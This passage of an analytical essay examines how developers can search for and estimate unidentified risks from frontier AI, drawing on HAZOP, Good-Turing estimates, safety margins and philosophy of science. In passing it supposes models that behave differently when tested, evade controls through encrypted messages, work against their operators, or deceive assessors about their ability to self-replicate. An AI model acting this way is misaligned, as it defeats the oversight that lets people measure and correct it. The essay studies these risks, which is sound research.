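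*From Silos to Systems* focuses more on what engineers should analyse. It argues that AI models do not operate alone in real products, and that their probabilistic behaviour makes hazards harder to predict. It therefore adapts STPA to cover the whole process of developing and deploying an AI system, including the people and institutions involved. In the molecule example, the analysis would cover the sign-up form and the reviewer's working hours as well as the model.

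Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose the most detailed search of this kind. Instead of dividing a plant into pipes and vessels, assessors divide an AI system into "aspects" of four types: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the tools, connections and settings that let it act), and the areas of life in which it could do harm. They go through the aspects in turn and look for hazards in several ways:

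- They suppose that one aspect reaches the highest level plausible for that system while the others stay the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For example, the model might know no more than before but gain unrestricted access to the internet.
- They look for harm that comes from the system doing something well, and separately for harm that comes from it doing something badly.
- They consider pairs of aspects, since two harmless ones may be dangerous together.
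- They trace chains of events forward from the system to a harm, and backward from a harm to the system.

Looking for harm from success fills a gap in HAZOP, because a system that does harm by working well has not deviated from its design intent. Considering pairs of aspects is also valuable, but larger groups soon produce too many combinations to review. A patient team could work through the 1,225 pairs that fifty aspects would give, but not the 19,600 groups of three. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead of reviewing every combination.

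Wisakanto and colleagues expect the search to bring out risks that people understand but have overlooked, and to clarify known gaps. They acknowledge that it cannot fully deal with unknown unknowns, and that assessors may fix on the categories and examples in front of them and neglect stranger possibilities. Specialists from high-risk industries who reviewed the method liked its structure. Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to measure how many of the hazards it covers.

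In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) rely more on testing the model itself. They want developers and outsiders to supplement a review of known risks with open-ended testing for unexpected abilities or behaviour, without a fixed list of harms. They insist that testers explore the model systematically, with enough expertise, time and access, and that developers promise not to suppress outsiders' findings. Their example of a possible discovery is again a model that can take in very long texts, which could learn about biological weapons from documents a user supplies.

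The harm was already on the list, so the example gives some reason to expect that open-ended testing can find unlisted threats within a named class, but less reason to expect it to find a class that nobody has named.

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed unknown risks and complex interactions between causes as an open problem that existing techniques capture poorly, although they were familiar with HAZOP, the fishbone method and the work of Wisakanto and colleagues. They classified the problem as a challenge to traditional risk management rather than a failure to apply methods that experts already agree on, so it would remain even if every AI developer adopted the existing methods.

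### The missing design intent and boundary

The main criticism of applying these methods to AI is that they rely on a design intent and a system boundary, and a general-purpose model has neither in any useful sense. ICI could specify what each pipe in its phenol plant should carry, and how much. The equivalent for a chatbot might be "give useful answers to whatever people ask". Applying the guide word "other than" to that intent covers almost every form of misuse and error at once, which gives a team no particular question to investigate.

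Drawing a boundary is hard too. Ziosi and colleagues point out that other companies adapt frontier models and build them into their own products, so it becomes unclear who is a producer and who is a user. There is no standard way to list everything that depends on a given model, or to decide who is responsible where two products connect. A hazard can then arise at that connection if each company has studied only its own part.

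One reply is to start from the losses people want to avoid and work backward to their possible causes. People can agree that a model should not contribute to mass deaths or the collapse of a power grid without knowing what the model is for, so this largely avoids the need for a design intent. But the search becomes very wide, because mass death has countless possible causes and most have little to do with any particular model. The method also works only for losses that people already recognise. A broad loss such as "serious damage to human health" would have covered the harm from chlorofluorocarbons, but it would not have led anyone to examine the ozone layer.

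The other reply is to study a deployed system instead of a model. The molecule service has registered users, reviewers and rules, so a team can say what each part is supposed to do. HAZOP is probably most useful for AI when applied to deployed systems, since, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, many developers' safety frameworks pay less systematic attention to how people get access to a model and where they use it.

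This reply is limited because the study covers only the system the team chose. The same model may be used in thousands of other products, each needing its own study. Koessler and Schuett note that in STPA the system may include only the parts over which the organisation has some control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control, and there may be no reviewer or sign-up form left to analyse. A team can also define the system too narrowly. Wisakanto and colleagues make this criticism of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They say assessors may choose a narrower context than the one in which people will use the system, and so leave out some of the risks.

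### From a hazard to a threat model

When one of these searches succeeds, it produces a described hazard. In the molecule example, the team started with two terms in a table, "as well as" and "user", and ended with a scenario involving a reseller, a group of unvetted users and a reviewer with the wrong information. Once the team adds what those users might want, what abilities they need and how bad the result could be, it has a threat model that someone can design a test for.

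In Campos and colleagues' procedure, when open-ended testing turns up new and serious findings, staff sort them in several stages, perhaps using fishbone diagrams early on. They then work out in detail how the confirmed findings could lead to harm, and revise the risk assessment.

The engineers' reply therefore does not refute the objection. Someone who believes that every test needs a threat model can accept HAZOP, STPA and open-ended testing as ways of producing threat models, much as they can accept expert horizon scanning, in which specialists look out for emerging dangers. But the reply does undermine the idea that a developer can do nothing about a threat until somebody happens to describe it. A developer can assign people to search for unspecified threats and check whether they followed a set method. OpenAI's 2023 framework did not specify such a method for its own search for unknown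 unknowns.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret than one that finds a hazard. It may mean that few hazards remain, or that the team lacked the knowledge to recognise them, and the completed worksheet looks the same in both cases. The methods themselves do not estimate the remaining risk, and experiments are needed to measure how many hazards such searches usually miss.

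## The case that unidentified risk can be estimated as a whole

After a hazard search ends, an analyst may be able to estimate how much it missed without knowing what the missed hazards are. Insurers do something similar when they set money aside for accidents that customers haven't reported yet. They don't know who will claim, but they can estimate the total fairly well from earlier years.

People who think unidentified risk can be estimated as a whole draw on four kinds of evidence: how often testing still finds something new, how often safety arguments prove wrong, how much past estimates understated risk, and expert judgement. Estimates based on each kind depend on assumptions, and frontier AI satisfies some of them much better than others.

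### Missing mass

The best-understood method dates from 1953, when the statistician I. J. Good published an idea he had developed with Alan Turing. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next event observed will be of a kind not seen before:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once.

If an observation is the only one of its kind in the record, it would have been new had it come last. This is true of exactly f₁ of the n observations, so f₁/n is a fair guess at the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

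Suppose kind i turns up with probability pᵢ on each draw. On average, f₁/n equals the sum over all kinds of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the average missing mass after n − 1 draws rather than n. The resulting bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes. The estimate can be made without knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is, but the draws must be independent and come from a process that stays the same, and someone must be able to tell whether two observations are of the same kind.

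Here is an example with invented numbers. A company's red-teamers, testers who try to make a model misbehave, make 2,000 attempts, choosing each one at random from the same large pool of prompts. In 1,880 attempts the model does nothing harmful. In the other 120 it misbehaves in 17 different ways:

| Times each kind appeared | Number of kinds | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 46 |
| 31 | 1 | 31 |
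| 18 | 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |

Seven kinds appeared once, so the estimated missing mass is 7/2,000, or 0.35%. If people make a million similar requests a week, about 3,500 of them will lead to misbehaviour of a kind not on the list.

A related formula from the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many kinds have not been seen. It divides the square of the number of kinds seen once by twice the number seen twice, which here gives 49/6, or about eight more kinds. This is a minimum, since any number of extremely rare kinds could go unseen in 2,000 attempts.

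These results depend on how the testers sort what they find. If they put the seven one-off cases into a single "other" category, no kind has appeared exactly once and the estimated missing mass falls to zero, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Sorting too finely raises the estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula on language-model output and treats the results as upper bounds, because its sorting method counts some paraphrases as separate kinds.

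### Good-Turing in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the Good-Turing estimate to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each "kind" is a path an input can take through the tested program's code. In the paper's main example, a fuzzer tested a widely used image-reading library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

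The fuzzer found no crashes. Any undiscovered crash had to lie on an undiscovered path, so the chance of finding a new path was an upper limit on the chance of finding a crash. This partly answers the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. But Böhme's limit covers only the inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files, and an attacker can use others.

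Later work found that the estimate can be too high or too low. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, showed that it can be far too high when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. In their illustration, the hundredth run of a program reaches a long and rarely used branch. The number of pieces of code seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Their method instead counts the runs that contain at least one such piece, of which there are three, and gives 0.03. On real software, their method's typical error was a fifth of the original formula's.

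Underestimating the risk is more worrying than overestimating it, which only wastes testing time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates were substantially too low for fuzzers that adapt to what they have already discovered. An engineer who trusted those estimates might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. Human red-teamers also adapt, dropping tricks that fail and refining those that nearly work, so the simple formula could underestimate the remaining risk in their case too.

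### Good-Turing in AI testing

Researchers have started to apply missing mass to AI, though mostly not to hazards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it for facts missing from a model's training data, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses it for situations where a machine-learning system has too little data to be reliable.

The work closest to the question of unidentified threats is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* by Li, Hays and colleagues (2026). They want to determine when a developer has tested an AI agent enough. A developer who checks the Good-Turing estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. Li and colleagues avoid this with a method based on betting.

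In a simplified version, a gambler starts with £1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in each session is below 10%. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance is 10% or more, the game is at best fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. A developer who sees the gambler reach £20 can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. Starting with 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure would be enough. The full method averages over many sizes of bet and many starting times, because early sessions usually bring many new failures and would ruin anyone who bet from the beginning.

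Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had sorted the failures into 538 categories. At first, the chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure was about 15%. It fell slowly, and the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it was below 10%. The method's upper limit on this chance held throughout in 97.3% of trials, against a target of 95%. So the method works, but the results also show that new kinds of failure can keep appearing over thousands of sessions, even when an agent does one type of work. The judge counted any concrete failure, so these figures don't measure severe harm.

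### The limits of repeated sampling

The most obvious objection is that an attacker does not choose requests at random. Suppose a strange wording that defeats a model's safeguards turns up once in ten million ordinary requests. Sampling will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovers it can use it in every request.

Li and colleagues' method can correct for differences between testing and real use if the developer knows how much more common each request is in real use than in testing, and if that ratio has an upper limit. If no request is more than 50 times as common in real use, the 0.35% in the invented example becomes at most 17.5%. Nobody knows the ratio for a determined attacker, and it may have no useful limit.

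Another objection is that the counts apply only to the model tested. Its successor may fail in different ways, so the developer has to repeat the testing. That is tolerable if a few thousand automated sessions are enough, but less so if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because failures in testing and in real use then come from different processes, however carefully the developer chooses the tasks.

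The most serious limitation is that missing mass ignores severity. A deleted file and a mass death each count as one new kind of failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no sampling method can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if that harm can be unbounded. Even a large test cannot rule out rare failures. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in a million sessions, testers need about three million sessions in a row without it. A model that handles a billion sessions could still produce the event up to a thousand times.

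Testers also have to recognise failures. An engineer who inspected thousands of refrigerators in 1935 would not have recorded any damage to the ozone layer. Missing mass therefore works well for failures that are fairly frequent, visible within a session and due to ordinary use, but most threats in safety frameworks do not fit that description.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Catastrophes are too rare to count in this way, so Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn to a different record: how often careful arguments turn out to be wrong. When experts put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, they really mean one in a billion if their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

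P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given that A is true. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure.

An argument can be flawed in its theory, its model or its calculations. Overlooking a threat is usually a fault in the model. For example, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had left out the contribution of lithium-7, even though they understood the theory well and knew the stakes were high.

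The method requires an estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They also discuss an analysis that put the risk of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to measure.

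That analysis did have a flaw. Part of the case for safety was that the Earth and stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean the danger is real.

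Suppose a developer argues that a new AI model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. (These numbers are also invented.) Outside reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, perhaps because its list of threats is incomplete, and put the chance of catastrophe in that case at 1 in 200. The first term is about 1 in 105,000 and the second is 1 in 4,000, for a total of about 1 in 3,850. Making the listed threats ten times less likely would hardly change the total, but halving the chance that the argument is unsound would reduce it by nearly half.

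Assuming a 5% chance that an argument is unsound is not especially pessimistic. Anthropic's case about misalignment depends on eight claims, including that its threat modelling is sufficient. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be nearly 8%.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what value to give P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Critics can fairly object that the formula therefore only replaces one unknown with another, but it can still be used to work out what someone would have to believe to accept a risk. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion lives at stake. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety report is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be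 below 0.15% to stay within that limit. Anyone who relies on the report to justify going ahead then has to argue that the chance is that low.

This discipline is useful when experts give extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who put the probability of a black-hole disaster at that collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that he had overlooked something was surely much larger.

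Two other objections are weaker. The first is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That is true of moderate estimates, but if the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. The second is that the formula would forbid everything, since even an argument that dropping a pencil is safe could be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. People can describe plausible mechanisms for frontier AI, so its risk does not cancel out in this way.

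A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, because both then have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. Two reviews that start from the same list of threats are not independent, because they share its omissions. An argument that staff could detect and stop a model in time would be a better second argument, because it depends much less on what the list contains.

### Margins in engineering

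Engineers can also compare old risk estimates with what happened later, and the Space Shuttle has an unusually full record for this. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA's management put the probability of an accident at 1 in 100,000, according to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* lists two early estimates by consultants. The first, from 1982, relied on engineering judgement and gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The second, from 1983, made more use of data and gave about 1 in 35.

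Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flights to reconstruct how the Shuttle's risk had changed over time. By this reconstruction, the first flight had about a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and it fell substantially only after the Challenger accident and the loss of Columbia in 2003. collectSPACE reports that John Shannon, the Shuttle's programme manager, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time".

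Benjamin and colleagues then took out what the two accidents had revealed, to see what a detailed analysis could have predicted beforehand. Just before the 25th flight, the full risk was about five times the predictable risk, and before the 87th it was about three times. They found similar gaps elsewhere:

- An American study in 1975 predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world had seen three in about 15,000 reactor-years, roughly four times the predicted rate.
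- Among launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999, 28% of early launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches.

They suggest a margin based on this record. Analysts estimate the known risk, choose a ratio m that suits the project, and multiply the known risk by (1 + m) to estimate the total. The main entries in their guidelines are roughly as follows.

| Ratio m | Type of project |
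|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or similar uses, after which the risk has levelled off |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, familiar technology, and safety ahead of cost and schedule |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety still ahead of cost and schedule |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure and new technology, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety |
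| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure and new technology, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety |

If a space agency accepts a total risk of at most 1 in 500 and m is 4, the known risks must add up to no more than 1 in 2,500. The agency can set this limit without guessing what the other causes are.

The Shuttle figures are less relevant to unspecified threats than they look because, as Benjamin and colleagues point out, engineers already knew about the causes of both accidents. They knew that rubber seals could fail in the cold and that falling foam could damage the vehicle, but NASA had underestimated these risks. The nuclear record is better evidence for causes missing from the analysis. The 1975 study had not considered the poor control-room instruments that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators' errors at Chernobyl were outside the scope of existing analyses.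 However, two accidents are too little data to estimate a ratio with much confidence.

The bigger obstacle for AI is that the margin has to multiply an estimate of known risk, and frontier AI has no full-scope estimate. Benjamin and colleagues say that their ratios do not apply when the known risk comes from a limited analysis that leaves out potentially important sources. Anthropic's rating of "low" is not a number that can be multiplied by five. The ratio also falls over time only because people learn from failures. For the rockets in the study, the risk halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each fault once it had appeared. After an AI catastrophe, developers may not have the chance to make that many attempts.

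Nuclear regulators are more cautious about putting a number on what a risk analysis leaves out. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, distinguishes uncertainty about a risk model's inputs, uncertainty about the model itself, and completeness uncertainty, which comes from causes of harm missing from the analysis. In a draft of the NRC's guidance, completeness uncertainty covers both phenomena nobody has recognised and known factors that have no agreed method of analysis. The guidance deals with it partly through monitoring, feedback and corrective action, so plant operators are expected to keep looking for problems after the calculation is finished.

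The car industry has gone further towards measuring unknown hazards. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that automated driving and driver assistance systems can cause when nothing has broken, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to shrink the group of unknown hazardous scenarios by driving in varied conditions and simulating unusual combinations of events. They compare the results with a target they set beforehand. If the target is one serious event per 100 million kilometres, a fleet must drive about 300 million kilometres without one to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target.

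This is sampling again, and it suits cars because roads change slowly and a crash is easy to recognise, though a major software update weakens the evidence gathered before it. Developers of a general-purpose model have no unit of use comparable to the kilometre driven, because an hour of help with spreadsheets is little evidence about an hour of help with chemistry.

### Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks

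The best-known estimate of unidentified risk is a direct judgement by Toby Ord. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential) over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. That total included 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks that people will create, the same as for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values.

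Ord bases this last figure on a historical comparison. Scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of the ones in his book. He sees no sign that people have slowed down in discovering or creating such risks, and because humanity is also becoming more powerful, he thinks some of the new ones could be substantial. He says all his figures are rough and could easily be off by a factor of three, so this one could be anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

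The comparison with 1930 is good evidence that today's list of risks is incomplete. It is much weaker evidence for Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, because an unforeseen risk may turn out to be small, and none of the risks missing from the 1930 list has caused an existential catastrophe so far. Someone could accept Ord's account of history and still prefer 1 in 300. Experiments can test how well people judge the size of what a list leaves out. Ord's figure also covers every technology over a whole century, so it is not an estimate of the risk from a particular AI model.

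### Updating on "none of the above"

A probability for unidentified threats should change as evidence comes in. The usual method is Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence. The hypothesis "this model will help novices make a known weapon" predicts high scores on virology tests, so low scores count against it. A catch-all hypothesis, which amounts to "none of the above", has no definite content, so it gives no definite prediction to compare with the evidence. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss this problem in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021).

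Suppose assessors start with a 5% probability that a model poses some severe threat missing from their list. The model then passes a set of tests, which it had an 80% chance of passing if there was no such threat. If there was one, the model's chance of passing could be anything from 0 to 100%. Bayes' rule then gives an updated probability anywhere between zero and about 6%. Passing the tests can't have raised the probability by much, but the assessors can't conclude that it lowered the probability.

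A related problem is how to adjust the probabilities of known possibilities when a new threat is found. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose keeping their relative probabilities the same. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule, because a new idea can change those relative probabilities. For example, staff who see a model sending encrypted messages may think it is more likely to be evading controls than working normally. If someone then realises that a recent update could have made one of the model's ordinary tools encrypt its traffic, it becomes more likely than before, relative to evasion, that the model is working normally.

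It is also unclear whether discovering a new threat should raise or lower the probability assigned to the catch-all. The threat is no longer unidentified, which is a reason to lower the probability, but its discovery suggests that the original list was poor, which is a reason to raise it. The Good-Turing formula gives a definite answer because it treats threats as repeated draws from one process. A newly found kind has appeared once, so it increases f₁ and usually raises the estimate.

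The best reply to Steele and Stefánsson's objection is that assessors can use the records of reactors and rockets to estimate how often similar lists of threats have turned out to be incomplete, even though they cannot say what evidence to expect from an unknown threat. They must then choose which past lists are similar enough, and there is little agreement about that for frontier AI.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

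The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They see three ways to justify a forecast. Forecasters can use the record of similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. They can calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Otherwise they have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom on that basis. They add that nobody can check how well forecasters predict events this rare, because there are too few outcomes to score.

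Their argument was about AI risk in general, and it applies even more strongly to the part of the risk that nobody can describe. It is weaker against estimates of missing mass, because testers can check those against further draws, as Li and colleagues did.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough numbers, arguing that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that analysts often have to derive them from experts' qualitative views. When doing nothing is one of the options, waiting for better figures is also a choice. This argument is persuasive up to a point. A government that refuses to use any estimate of unidentified risk still acts on an assumption about it, often that the risk is zero, which is harder to defend than most of the alternatives.

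But needing a number does not make a particular number reliable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts, and their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, still lists the scope of AI risk models and how to validate them among the open questions. Until those questions are answered, people who demand that developers publish a figure for total risk will get one that outsiders can't check.

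The accuracy of risk estimates for the Shuttle depended heavily on how they were made. A reconstruction put the risk for the first flight at about 1 in 12. Management's figure was too low by a factor of more than 8,000, and the consultants who relied on engineering judgement were off by a factor of at least 80. The consultants who examined the data more closely, two years after that flight, were off by a factor of three.

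## The case that the gap cannot be closed

A developer could run every known hazard search, collect every useful statistic and still miss some threats. Some writers give four main arguments that this will always be true. Nobody can know future discoveries in advance. Researchers have often overlooked possibilities that later proved right. A more capable opponent will think of moves that the defender cannot. Describing a threat can help to spread it. These arguments are independent, and they do not all rule out the same thing.

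### Popper on future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the steps of the argument from Popper's own summary:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
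3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of these theories is misguided.

The second step is the important one for AI. Popper's short defence is that people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow, because the discovery would then already have happened. Kanitscheider (1999), in *Humans and Future Communication Systems*, applies the argument to technical instruments as well as scientific discoveries, and a weapon is a technical instrument. To test whether a model could help someone build a weapon that nobody has invented, assessors would need to describe the materials, the steps and the conditions under which it works. If they got all of that right, they would have invented the weapon.

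According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the second step is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such question, and Popper's definition doesn't show that important discoveries lie ahead. The article accepts that they probably do, because the past is full of knowledge that no one anticipated. So the claim that some future weapons are missing from today's lists depends on history as well as logic.

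Popper conceded that his short defence was not a logical proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts his longer, formal argument that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. That argument leaves open whether someone else can predict them, so one laboratory may be able to specify a weapon that another has not yet thought of.

A second objection is that people can foresee a discovery in outline. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb in a similar way. On 12 September 1933, he read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", and soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody discovered that uranium could split until late 1938, so for five years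 Szilard knew the mechanism and had some idea of the energy involved, but didn't know which material would work. No one could have designed a targeted test from that, but an assessor would have known which branch of physics to watch.

Popper also wrote that his argument did not refute every kind of social prediction, and gave the example of economic theories that predict what will happen under certain conditions. "If a model can run a laboratory project unaided, more people will be able to make pathogens" is a prediction of this kind, and a developer can act on it.

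Popper's argument also gives no reason to think that the discoveries we cannot predict will be mostly harmful. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who wrongly predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation because he could not know how much farming would improve. Defences against a future weapon may be just as impossible to specify today as the weapon itself.

### Bostrom's urn

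In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) illustrates how bad an unforeseen discovery could be by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

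Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that it had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Governments would have had to close physics departments or confiscate glass, and he expects that many cities would have been destroyed anyway. Nobody in 1933 could have known that nuclear weapons would be hard to make.

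Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crime and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

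Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical, writing in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that people reason badly about policy when they concentrate on very unlikely but extreme cases. The urn is best understood as describing what is at stake if the list is incomplete. It provides no evidence about how many black balls there are, or whether a particular AI model will help someone draw one.

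### Unconceived alternatives

Popper was concerned with what nobody can know yet, whereas the philosopher Kyle Stanford studies possibilities that people could have considered at the time but did not. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), Stanford restates his view that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even when the available evidence supported those alternatives reasonably well. He infers that today's best theories probably have such overlooked alternatives too.

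*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises his main cases, which come from the study of heredity. Charles Darwin believed that the features of parents directly caused the features of their offspring. He did not consider that both might have a common cause, which biologists now call genetic material. Francis Galton assumed that each unit of hereditary information took effect automatically, and did not consider that its effect might depend on other units. August Weismann did not conceive of a way for specialised cells to keep complete copies of the organism's hereditary information.

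Stanford criticizes eliminative inference, in which people list the possible explanations, rule out all but one and accept what remains. This is reliable only if the list includes every plausible explanation. A developer reasons in much the same way when it goes through its threat models, finds that a new model enables none of those threats, and concludes that the model is safe.

Critics reply that Stanford's evidence is mostly about individuals. Darwin had few colleagues working on heredity, whereas modern scientific communities are large and well connected, and may catch what any one member misses. Stanford answers that scientists have also become less free to pursue unorthodox ideas, because their jobs and grants depend on the approval of their peers. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies higher when they supported conventional treatments than when they supported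 unorthodox ones, even when the evidence was equally strong. AI developers may have a similar problem. They consult many of the same kinds of specialists and test for much the same categories of harm, so several companies can easily overlook the same threat.

Ruhmkorff's objection is more damaging. He compares scientists who overlook alternative theories to people who are bad at noticing tigers. Being bad at noticing tigers doesn't mean there is always one nearby. Stanford's cases are all theories that scientists later replaced, so each was bound to have an overlooked alternative. Stanford cannot include current theories, because nobody can yet say whether they have one. Histories of technological hazards have the same bias. People remember chlorofluorocarbons, but few write about a product whose original list of hazards turned out to be complete. Scientists only recently recognised the potentially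 catastrophic threat from mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. This is good evidence that experts still overlook large dangers, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many are left.

Ruhmkorff later argued, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), that scientists may eventually gather evidence that no plausible alternatives remain. That seems unlikely to happen soon for frontier AI, where the systems under study change every few months.

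Stanford's argument also gives some reason for optimism about searching for threats. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, distinguish what nobody has conceived from what nobody could conceive. They point out that Stanford needs his alternatives to have been conceivable at the time, since it makes little sense to fault people for missing what they could not have conceived. If a threat is conceivable, a better search might find it. The record of oversights is therefore a reason both to put more effort into methods such as HAZOP and to doubt any claim that they have found everything.

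### A more capable opponent

No one was trying to hide Darwin's overlooked alternative, but an attacker, or an AI model working against its operators, may look for whatever the defenders have missed. Defenses that cover 99% of the possible attacks could then stop only 1% of the real ones, because the opponent chooses from what is left.

Mowshowitz thinks developers are bound to fail if they defend only against moves they can describe in detail. He made this point about OpenAI's 2025 decision not to track autonomous replication until someone could name a specific harm that would result from it. He also suggested that an extremely persuasive model could convince people that it lacked this ability, in which case assessors could no longer rely on their own judgement.

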